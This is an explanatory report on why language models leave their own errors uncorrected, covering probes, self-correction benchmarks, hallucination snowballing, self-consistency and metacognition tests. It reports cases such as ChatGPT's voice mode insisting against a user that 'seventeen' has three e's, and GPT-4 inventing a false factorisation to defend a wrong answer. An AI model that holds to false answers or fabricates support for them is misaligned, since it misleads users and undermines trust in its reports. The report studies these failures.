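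Qwen-2.5's accuracy on the matching errors rose by "around 81%". This must mean percentage points, a rise from 12.4% to about 93%. A relative gain of 81% would bring it to only 22%, which would hardly close the gap, and the researchers say the gap closed. Its accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall markedly. The mathematical Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini also improved a great deal, while Llama improved only modestly. The researchers attribute Llama's result to the simplicity of their method, but Llama's check may also work somewhat differently.

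Another result also hints that timing matters. Phi-3-Mini caught 41% of matching errors without any help, the highest rate of any model tested, and Bertolazzi and colleagues found substantial information about the correct result in its middle layers. With only four models, this could be a coincidence.

The experiment covered only sums of two single-digit numbers and models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The models judged a solution given in the prompt with a single word, without being able to work it out again first. The method for finding the important connections is approximate and may have missed some. Larger models may compute easy sums earlier, or have heads that check the arithmetic as well as the digits.

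Some evidence suggests that larger models also compute answers late. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined where five models settle their answers to 48 plain arithmetic problems each. Four, including one with 24 billion parameters, did so near the last layer every time, and usually in the last layer itself. Gemma-3-27B settled fewer than half of its answers late and many of the others close to the first layer. A check in the middle layers would therefore come too early in some larger models, but not necessarily in all. The study didn't look at how these models check sums.

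### Absent or unused

When a model fails to object to a wrong answer, its hidden states may contain no useful signal, or they may contain one that doesn't reach the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, devised a way to tell these cases apart. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time.

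The model's answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones at all. Yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.96, even on kinds of argument the probe had not been trained on. The model's own scores for "yes" and "no" separated them almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.89. As an invented example, suppose "yes" beats "no" by 6 points for a valid conclusion and by 4 for an invalid one. The model will say "yes" to both, because both margins are above zero. A rule that accepted only margins above 5 would get both right.

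Villuri and colleagues fitted one such cut-off, always testing it on kinds of argument they hadn't used to set it, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins so that zero became a sensible cut-off. The model's error signal reached its output probabilities but didn't change its answers, because its bias towards "yes" was always too large. That is also a failure of calibration, so on this task the self-monitoring and calibration accounts describe the same fault.

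The method does not always find a signal. On a task about an ant moving around a grid, the same model again answered "yes" every time. For longer routes, its scores and the probe were both little better than guessing, at 0.54 and 0.58, so no cut-off could have corrected those answers. This makes the positive result on logic more believable, since a probe prone to false positives would presumably have produced one here too.

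In the larger Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe was only about 0.01 better than the model's own scores. A little information still failed to reach the output, since the probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly. Villuri and colleagues conclude that anyone who can see the token probabilities can recover most "hidden knowledge", but they limit this claim to their controlled test. When they had models write out conclusions in full, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did, so that setting couldn't show whether the models held any extra information. Some of the signal in the logic test also came from conclusions that sounded implausible regardless of the premises.

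For simple sums, these results suggest that models have the information needed to detect an error but don't use it. The strongest evidence is the copying experiment in *The Validation Gap*, because it changed the model's verdict using information the model had already computed. The small models had both the correct sum and the written sum, but nothing in them compared the two, so they had no actual error signal. For obscure facts, it remains a serious possibility that models lack even the information for such a signal, because difficulty explains so much of what probes find.

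## Why models leave their own mistakes and contradictions standing

In September 2026, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, reports that it answered three, spelled out "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n" and still gave the count as three. Husk pointed out several times that it had just spelled four. The system finally replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three."

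ChatGPT told Husk it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that an older voice model, GPT-Live-1, had answered. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), this model can delegate deeper reasoning to other models, but the employee said it had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's objection wouldn't trigger a handover, and the employee called this a "good point".

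Tokens hide individual letters from the model, which could explain its first wrong count. This explains the later ones less well, because by then the model had named each letter separately. In July, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* had reported that the same voice model answered "two" to the same question. Its count changed between conversations but stayed the same within each. Two videos are weak evidence, but this pattern would be expected if a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. In the terms of the self-monitoring account, Husk did the monitoring for the model, but control still failed.

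### The same mistake in a user's message and in a model's answer

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat a mistake differently when it appears in their own answer. One question was "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", with the wrong answer "The answer is 3." In the external condition, Tsui put both the question and the wrong answer in the user's message. In the internal condition, Tsui put the wrong answer in the model's own reply and let the model continue from there. In the published example, the model told the user that the answer was 2 in the external condition, but in the internal condition it stopped without correcting the error.

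A model that corrects the user's error but not its own clearly has the knowledge to correct it. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own answer) / (share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 30% of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 1 − 0.30/0.80, or 62.5%. A model that corrects both at the same rate has a blind spot of zero.

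The benchmark has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A or which of two numbers is larger. For the second, GPT-4.1 planted a mistake in the solutions to 1,313 school mathematics problems. The third has 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model actually made. Tsui tested 14 openly available models, none of them in a reasoning mode, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors that the models corrected. Its last column gives the share when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own answer.

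| Type of error | In the user's message | In the model's own answer | In its own answer, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School problems with a planted mistake | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems with a model's mistake | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models varied widely around the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own answers, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

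Most companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply, so Tsui could test only two commercial models, both from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had its largest blind spot on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7% of users' errors but only 42.7% of its own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the finding applies mainly to models that answer without reasoning first.

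Part of the gap may come from the test's design. A user's message calls for a reply, and a model that replies will often work out the answer again. A model that has just written "The answer is 3." has a complete answer and can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the speaker and the position in the conversation change together, and so does not claim that models recognise text as their own. The test shows that the model could have corrected its error if it had gone back to the question, but not whether anything inside the model detected the error.

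### Why models correct users more readily

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. People who write example answers for an assistant usually write polished ones, with no mistakes and so no corrections. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "No", in several public collections of training examples. In five ordinary collections, at least 95% of the examples contained no more than one such word. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Those examples are also much longer, and "however" has many other uses, so the count exaggerates the contrast.

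In a more direct test, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on corrections, using 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model became much better at correcting its mathematical errors even though over 98% of the examples came from other subjects, so it had apparently learned a general habit of correction.

The 76% somewhat overstates the gain because the blind spot measures how often the model corrects its own errors relative to how often it corrects users' errors. On the trivial questions, the blind spot fell from 82.9% to 8.8%, but this was partly because the trained model corrected fewer of the users' errors, 67.8% instead of 79.7%. If that share had stayed the same, the blind spot would have fallen to about 22%. The share of its own errors that the model corrected still rose substantially, from 13.6% to 61.9%.

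Tsui also looked for the cause in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded the hidden state at the last token of an error, once in the model's answer and once in the user's message, and averaged the difference over many errors. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that researchers can add to or subtract from a hidden state. Subtracting it moves the hidden state towards the one the model has when a user makes the error.

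With this change, Llama corrected up to 31.4% of the planted mistakes in its own school mathematics, compared with 1.9% before. A random direction of the same size raised the rate to only 2.8%. Qwen's rate rose from 19.0% to 60.8%. Both models closed roughly half of the gap between how often they corrected their own errors and how often they corrected users' errors, so who seems to be speaking affects whether a model corrects a mistake. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting itself, as if its own answer had become a user's message.

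Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average, without any training. It hardly moved the hidden states along the direction Tsui had found, so it must work in some other way. Tsui suspects that models learned in pretraining that people who write "wait" tend to reconsider what they have just written. If so, next-token statistics can help correct errors as well as cause them, because the added word makes a correction the likely continuation.

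"Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong. Tsui added it only to wrong answers, so the results don't show how often it would make a model abandon a right one. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study in which attempts to self-correct sometimes turned correct answers into incorrect ones.

### Showing models the errors they really made

All these figures come from errors that Tsui inserted into the models' answers. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made on their own in answering mathematics and factual questions, and presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. In one collection of mathematics problems, leaving out the two hardest sources raised the range to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

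Tsui treats these percentages as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. That minimum may be slightly too high, because showing a model an error also gives it a second attempt at the question, and some second attempts succeed by luck.

The 64.5% is therefore a poor guide to how many real errors models could fix but don't. A model would almost never make a planted error such as 1 + 1 = 3, so it can easily recognize the error as wrong. A model's own mistakes are answers that it rated as likely, and it may well rate them as likely again. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) supports this. It found that models can retract their own wrong answers but rarely do, and that they fail to retract an answer when their internal states represent it as correct. Changing those internal states changed how often the models retracted answers.

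The result is mixed for the self-monitoring account. Models leave some errors standing that they could correct, but small models answering hard questions seem unable to recognise most of their errors. Elementary errors should be easier to recognise, and an older experiment on easily checked claims found much higher rates of recognition.

### Defending a wrong first answer

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token, before working through the problem. That answer was often wrong, and the models then justified it with a false claim.

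GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 was not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. Across the three kinds of question, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as wrong in a new session, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern snowballing, because an early mistake leads a model to make further mistakes that it would otherwise have avoided.

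The correct reply to most of these follow-up questions was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well. Still, differences between the tasks probably explain most of the large gap between these results and Tsui's 4.3% to 10.8%. Zhang and colleagues asked about one small claim at a time, such as whether 3 divides 10,733. Tsui showed the model a whole flawed answer and counted a success only if the model then reached the right answer. Many elementary errors are more like the small claims, though the models that Zhang and colleagues tested are now very old.

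When the researchers told the models to think step by step before answering, the errors about senators disappeared and those about primes fell to 10% or less. But when the models made a mistake in the reasoning itself, they still followed it with more false claims that fit the mistake. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then invented a third to complete the list.

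### Do errors have to accumulate?

Snowballing seems to support a well-known argument that long answers are bound to fail. Suppose that a model gets each step right with a probability of 99% and that a single wrong step ruins the answer. The probability of completing 100 steps correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

According to this argument, the chance of having made no mistakes is below 1% after 500 steps. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a source of the argument. They reject its assumptions that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that each step is independent of the others, and that mistakes can't be corrected.

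If the same model repaired 80% of its wrong steps before they affected the result, its effective error rate would fall to 0.2% per step, and it would complete 100 steps correctly 82% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that software that checks each step and goes back after a mistake could prevent errors from compounding, as long as the model usually predicts the next step well.

Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that only a few tokens carry much risk. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and they call these key tokens. The others mostly follow from grammar and the words just before them. For a text of n tokens, k of them key, they propose

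P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. With invented rates of 1% for nine key tokens and 0.01% for the other 91, a text of 100 tokens comes out right about 91% of the time. Nobody has measured all the quantities in the formula together on one benchmark, as Arbuzov and colleagues concede. If the error rate for key tokens were 10%, the result would be 38%, about as bad as in the original argument.

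### Earlier mistakes make new ones likelier

The compounding argument can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the error rate stays constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning.

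All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it might have caused this decline.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. They scored each turn by whether the change from the previous total was right, so an old mistake did not count against the model again. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy also fell as errors were added. Their size had solved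 the problem of length but not the effect of earlier mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that false statements even snowball faster in bigger models.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to next-token prediction. A transcript full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum, and larger models are better at continuing a text in the same manner. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had already suggested that a model might register that its output was wrong and then carry on as if its task were to produce wrong output. Registering an error would then make the next one more likely. This suggestion remains a conjecture, since these results would look the same if the model merely copied a pattern.

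The effect depends on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models reliably kept a counter that rose by one at each step, over runs in which they would have failed to keep a running total. The effect also disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, even if every earlier answer was wrong. These models did not refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning, so they may have avoided the effect by solving the problem afresh, without noticing that anything was wrong. Asking models without a reasoning mode to verify their answers did not fully remove the effect, but deleting the earlier turns helped.

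This may explain the argument over "seventeen". Each time the voice model repeated "three", it added another example of the wrong answer to the conversation. However, OpenAI has not said why the model kept giving the same answer, and training a model to resist users who insist on false claims could produce the same behavior.

Tsui suggests that a second model could catch errors the first one leaves uncorrected, because it would receive them as someone else's text. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) shows a limit to this idea. It followed false statements through a chain of models in which each worked on the previous one's output. A wrong figure was easy to compare with the source at first, but later models built it into conclusions that were much harder to check. A single check after the first stage caught 75.4% of the false statements. The share that got through was 42.2 percentage points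 lower with checks between the stages than with a check at the end of the chain, although both used the same tools.

### Rejecting an answer they have just given

In snowballing, a model states something in an answer that it rejects when asked about it separately. Researchers call the general problem generator-validator inconsistency, where the answers a model produces as a generator conflict with its judgments of answers as a validator. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a consistent model as one that never generates an answer it believes to be incorrect. No current model is likely to meet this standard strictly, because sampling can always draw an unlikely token. *RankAlign* (2025) argues for a broader test, in which the two roles should agree about all candidate answers, not only those the model produced.

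Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how consistent ten leading models were, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something with a certain property, such as an example of a concept, then asked it whether its output had that property. The tests covered 491 concepts. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example and listed attributes such as being clearly marked, then denied that the example had all of them.

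Some tests are easier to pass by chance than others, so the study adjusts the scores:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score is adjusted for chance agreement, which is 50% on a yes-or-no test, so a model that accepts 80% of its own outputs scores (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.60. The ten models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own single examples of a concept, but only 0.60 when they judged their own lists of examples. They therefore contradicted themselves fairly often on some tests, though a list also gives a model more chances to include a bad example.

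Some of the disagreement was random. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92.3% of each test's runs gave its usual result. A contradiction also doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. The model may have produced a bad example and correctly rejected it, or produced a good one and wrongly rejected it.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models on a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. If a model relies on the same false information when it answers and when it checks the answer, it will produce a wrong answer and then approve it.

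The link is not strong evidence that consistency causes mistakes. It appeared only in comparisons between the ten models. Within a single model, the concepts applied most consistently were not the ones with the most mistakes. Much of the association also came from one test, which measured whether a model would approve an answer supported by incomplete reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves everything it writes would score well on many of these tests and catch none of its own errors.

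## How models' self-monitoring compares with people's

People make mistakes too, but they catch many of them unprompted, sometimes within a fraction of a second. In its strongest form, the self-monitoring account is that models make so many elementary errors because they largely lack this ability.

### How people register their own errors

In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided thinking into two levels. The lower level does a task, such as adding a column of figures, and the upper level oversees it. Monitoring carries information about accuracy up, and control sends adjustments down. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* explains that either can occur without the other. A student who suspects that a total is wrong but hands it in anyway is monitoring without control, while redoing every total, whether or not it looks wrong, is control without monitoring.

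Some human monitoring is very fast. When people press the wrong key in a task that requires quick responses, electrodes on the scalp record a dip in voltage, called the error-related negativity, that peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later. According to *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, psychologists still disagree about what causes it and how it relates to noticing the error. Early studies found the same dip whether or not people noticed their errors, but some later studies, reviewed in *Error awareness and the insula*, found a smaller dip when they didn't. A slower signal, the error positivity, follows 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error and is a better guide to whether the person noticed it.

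Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) separated the two signals in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*. They asked 33 people to classify the middle letter in a row by pressing a key, and to ignore the letters on either side, which always belonged to a different key. On a third of the trials, a mask hid the middle letter, so participants couldn't know the right key, but they did know that the key for the outer letters was wrong. Most of them could report pressing that key by accident. These errors produced the slower signal but not the fast one.

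People can therefore notice an error even when the fast response doesn't occur. That response seems to need some representation of the right answer to compare with the answer given. The small models that accepted 5 + 8 = 16 made no such comparison.

The fast signal doesn't ensure a correction either. People often slow down after a mistake, which is a form of control but doesn't repair the mistake, and *Event-Related Potentials for Post-Error and Post-Conflict Slowing* links this slowing to the slower signal rather than the fast one. These experiments also study slips of the finger, whereas someone who believes that 10.11 is larger than 10.9 presses the intended key, so there may be no mismatch for the brain to register. Klein, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2013), in *Editorial for E-Book*, list inattention, lack of expertise, time pressure and ambiguity among the possible reasons people miss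 their own errors.

### Checking as a learned habit

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as deciding to double-check a sum. One hypothesis is that a built-in alarm protects people from some errors, but that they also rely on many small metacognitive habits they have learned, such as rereading a step that looks odd, recalling which conclusions were provisional before changing the subject, or arguing against a conclusion they like. Each habit may start as something people deliberately tell themselves to do. With practice it becomes quick and automatic, so they stop noticing it. Much of the skill is remembering to check at the right moment.

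The second half of the hypothesis is that models lack these habits because people seldom write down what they do automatically. Nearly every sentence in the training text is an example of grammar, but fewer passages show reasoning, and fewer still show someone managing that reasoning. A model that learns by predicting text would therefore pick up grammar first, reasoning second and checking last. Later training that rewards right answers might strengthen the habits a model learned in pretraining without creating many new ones. People, by contrast, can try out a habit, see whether it helps and practise it.

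This would explain how a model can solve a hard problem and still leave a wrong sum in its answer. It also fits Tsui's success in training a small model to correct itself. But that result suggests that at least some checking habits are easy to teach, so the gap looks less fundamental.

The argument is plausible but mostly conjecture. Nobody knows how many such habits people have, how they learn them or how many errors the habits prevent. The claim that models lack them rests partly on the impression that models reason like people who don't check their work unless told to.

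### People and models thinking aloud

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) provides the main direct evidence. Li, Kargupta and colleagues gave people and models the same 30 problems, none of which needed special expertise. Ten were story problems with a clear structure, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended cases. People recruited online talked while they worked, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen openly available reasoning models each wrote one chain of thought per problem, 450 in all. GPT-4.1 then searched every transcript for 28 elements of reasoning, including metacognitive ones such as assessing one's own knowledge and judging whether an approach is working.

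The models showed nearly every element of reasoning that people did, but at different times. When people went wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent and to include more remarks about what they did or didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when it was wrong, so their mistakes would often have been harder to notice than those in people's spoken reasoning. Models also monitored themselves less than people did on the open-ended problems, and most often began building a solution before working out what the problem involved.

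In a separate test, Li and colleagues gave models an outline of how successful solutions had proceeded. The strongest models' accuracy on loosely structured problems rose by 9.7 percentage points, so they evidently had abilities they didn't use unprompted. Weaker models became less accurate.

These results support the hypothesis less than they seem to. If people check their work automatically, they won't mention it aloud, so the transcripts will omit the checking that the hypothesis is about. A model's written reasoning can also differ from its computation, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 did. And the difference in self-monitoring appeared on open-ended problems, whereas elementary errors are wrong answers to questions with a definite right answer.

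### Handing a question to a teammate

Asking a model how confident it is is a poor test of monitoring, because the model can imitate the doubts people describe in its training text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by adapting experiments that let animals skip a trial when they are unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model gets a series of hard questions and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate. It has already seen how often the teammate was right on similar questions, and the aim is to maximize the team's score. Suppose the model and its teammate would each get half of the questions right. The team would score 50% if the model passed questions on at random, but 75% if it kept only the questions it would get right, because the teammate would solve half of the rest.

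Of the 17 models Ackerman tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by choosing when to answer, raised the team's score above that of its better member. The gain was 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on obscure facts. Ackerman also measured how closely each model's decision to answer matched whether it had got the question right in an earlier test, after allowing for visible cues such as the question's topic and length. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the highest score was 0.3. Newer models tended to do better.

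Part of the problem was that the models' token probabilities were a weak signal of whether their answers were right. Ackerman had these probabilities for some of the models, and they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 (guessing) and 0.75. The models also didn't make full use of this signal. When Ackerman compared their decisions with their earlier uncertainty, instead of with whether they had been right, the best score was still just under 0.5.

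Some models rarely handed a question to a teammate, even one with a perfect record. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering themselves, which suggests that post-training contributed. Other models followed misleading cues. Several handed over more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question had been wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to predict its usual answer and avoid it. Some models changed their answers more often than they did when Ackerman told them that the first answer had been lost in transmission. But even the best made only about half the changes they should have.

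### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* asks models to judge an answer they have just given. It put 524 questions from six areas of psychology to 20 leading models of early 2026. After each answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it, and then say whether it would bet on being right. The main measure is

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

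If a model withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, its delta is 40 percentage points. A model that withdraws both at the same rate has a delta of zero.

Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although it got every question right in four of the subjects. Eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by at least 15 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 39.4 points. The other six showed no consistent gap of this kind.

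A model's average can depend heavily on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 8.3 points on a test of learning and 93.0 on a test that includes questions like whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. The second test is the closest to the elementary errors this report covers. But judging by the published figures, Sonnet got only two of the test's 88 questions wrong, and it withdrew both of those answers along with six correct ones. Its average across the other four subjects is about 26.

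A model's accuracy seems almost unrelated to how well it monitors itself, so a high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't help much in predicting whether it will retract its mistakes. The paper reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the withdraw delta. This doesn't support its claim that the two rankings are "largely inverted", with the more accurate models generally worse at monitoring.

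*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that the responses of four of the 20 models were no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18. These decisions help a little, but a user who relied on them would still see many wrong answers that the model had kept.

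Cacioli accepts that keeping an answer may be a trained response rather than introspection, and asks only whether the choice carries information about accuracy. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't establish why a model keeps its answers. In the first analysis, Cacioli interpreted keeping every answer as monitoring without control, but a model with no error signal would also keep every answer. Only examining the model's token probabilities or hidden states could distinguish the two explanations, as it did for the small Qwen model that answered "yes" to every logic question.

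### Giving models their own scores

If control is the weak point, giving a model good information about its abilities should change little. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this as part of a larger study with 16 models and about 250,000 trials. Wang measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and classed those below the model's median as weak. The models then worked on 597 two-part tasks that combined subjects. In most versions of the test, they could answer each part, use a tool or hand it over.

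The table shows how often a model went ahead by itself in a weak subject and got the answer wrong.

| What Wang gave the model | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 60.0% |
| Its own scores in each subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and instructions for using them | 51.4% |
| No choice, because an outside program decided | 14.3% |

Wang concludes that models fail to use the information they have about themselves, and that outside constraints work better than giving them more of it. The second row is the best evidence for this, because the models were given the relevant information and failed just as often. The information did have some effect, since in a subset of 11 models the share of parts handed over rose from 10.2% to 15.3% with the scores, and to 23.5% with the instructions.

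The fall to 14.3% is much less informative, because the outside program sends work in weak subjects elsewhere and the measure counts only the model's own failures in those subjects, so it is bound to drop. Wang's headline figures for overall success also assume that whoever receives the work always gets it right. When Wang used the 50.2% accuracy observed among actual helpers, the share of tasks solved rose from 37% to 47%. About 39% of the transfers were unnecessary, because the model would have succeeded alone. Failed requests left gaps in more than a quarter of the experiment's records, and the estimated reduction in failures ranges from roughly 53% to 76% depending on the analysis.

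A score for a whole subject doesn't show which answers are wrong either. A model might correctly rate itself as weak at arithmetic but fail to detect that the answer 724 is wrong. Wang's experiment is therefore more a test of whether models plan around their weaknesses than of whether they detect mistakes.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Ackerman describes models' abilities as qualitatively different from humans', but tested no people. The comparison is based largely on introspection, such as the impression that people find it easier to tell whether they know a fact than whether they can reason out an answer. Ackerman calls for matching studies in humans to check this.

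Wang tested 20 people, and none of them made a confident failure in a weak subject, while even the most cautious model did so 38.7% of the time. But the participants got nearly all of the basic questions right, so they had no really weak subjects in which to fail. The result shows that they could do the tasks, but it gives almost no evidence of how well they would have recognised their own errors on harder ones.

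People's ability to judge their own accuracy varies by subject, as models' does. The variation between models is a bigger obstacle to a general comparison. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report on Ackerman's games, found that Claude models did unusually well for their general ability and Gemini models unusually badly. The later keep-or-withdraw test showed a similar contrast in newer models from the same companies. These differences probably come partly from post-training, so a finding that one model monitors itself worse than people do may not apply to another model.

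People can also notice a slip before anyone asks about it. The keep-or-withdraw test prompts the model to consider whether it is wrong after every answer, and the Delegate Game does so before every answer. Ordinary conversation has no such prompt, so these tests may overstate how often a model would consider this on its own.

### Weak monitoring, weak control or both

On hard questions, the tests point to failures of both monitoring and control. Ackerman's results are the most useful because they measure the signal separately from the decision. The token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers poorly, and the models acted on only part of the information in those probabilities. Wang blames control, but the same study also found a clear failure of monitoring. When asked how likely they were to succeed on tasks combining two subjects, all the models averaged more than 73% confidence,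 while their accuracy was below 54%.

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 130 ambiguous cases. From the smallest to the largest of four GPT models, scores for evaluating reasoning rose from 46.3 to 67.5 and scores for control rose from 62.1 to 82.3. Control also rose with size in most of the Gemma models. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but no better at control.

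When Abtahi and colleagues asked five models to review their analysis, the models revised an average of 37% of their claims. When given a checklist for identifying their least certain claim, the best counter-argument and any contradictions, they revised 96%. The models could change their answers, but needed specific instructions to change most of them. However, revising nearly every claim is hardly selective, and 100 of the cases had no single right answer, so the revisions can't be counted as corrections.

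Liu and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2026 and found it still unclear whether models have genuine metacognition or reproduce memorised patterns. Most of these tests are also difficult to apply to elementary errors, because they use hard or ambiguous questions on which a model may have no way of knowing that it is wrong. On easy questions, weak control is probably the larger problem. The models in Tsui's experiment often failed to correct trivial errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors in a user's message, so they had the knowledge and failed to apply it.

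## Why a well-calibrated base model still states falsehoods

Models catch few of their own mistakes, and more accurate confidence can lead a base model, which only continues text, to make more of them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a base model will state certain kinds of falsehood because its probabilities are accurate, even if its training text contained no errors. A year later, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know".

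### Good predictions and false statements

Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post that says who ate a tuna sandwich, where, on which day and why. The web has many such posts, and most of the lunches appear in only one of them. A phone keyboard's language model predicts this text well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes a whole post, the lunch it describes almost certainly never happened.

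Suppose, for example, that 20% of all statements about birthdays concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A good predictor must reserve 20% of its probability for such statements, because the training penalty, −log P, grows without limit as the probability of the actual text approaches zero. The model has no basis for preferring one date to another, so it does best by giving each of the 365 dates an equal share. When it generates statements about birthdays, one in five will be about an unfamiliar person, and 364 out of 365 of those will be false.

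When a well-calibrated base model has no information about someone's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, which matches that date's chance of being right. Its confidence is accurate but doesn't determine whether it answers. The falsehood arises when software samples one of the dates and the model's text presents it as fact. The model is also unlikely to add "actually, I have no idea", because people seldom write that after starting to state a birthday.

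### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues generalised this result by comparing writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. They start with a set of plausible responses and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a probability distribution p and contains only valid responses. The base model's distribution is p̂ ("p-hat"), and its error rate, err, is the total probability of E under p̂.

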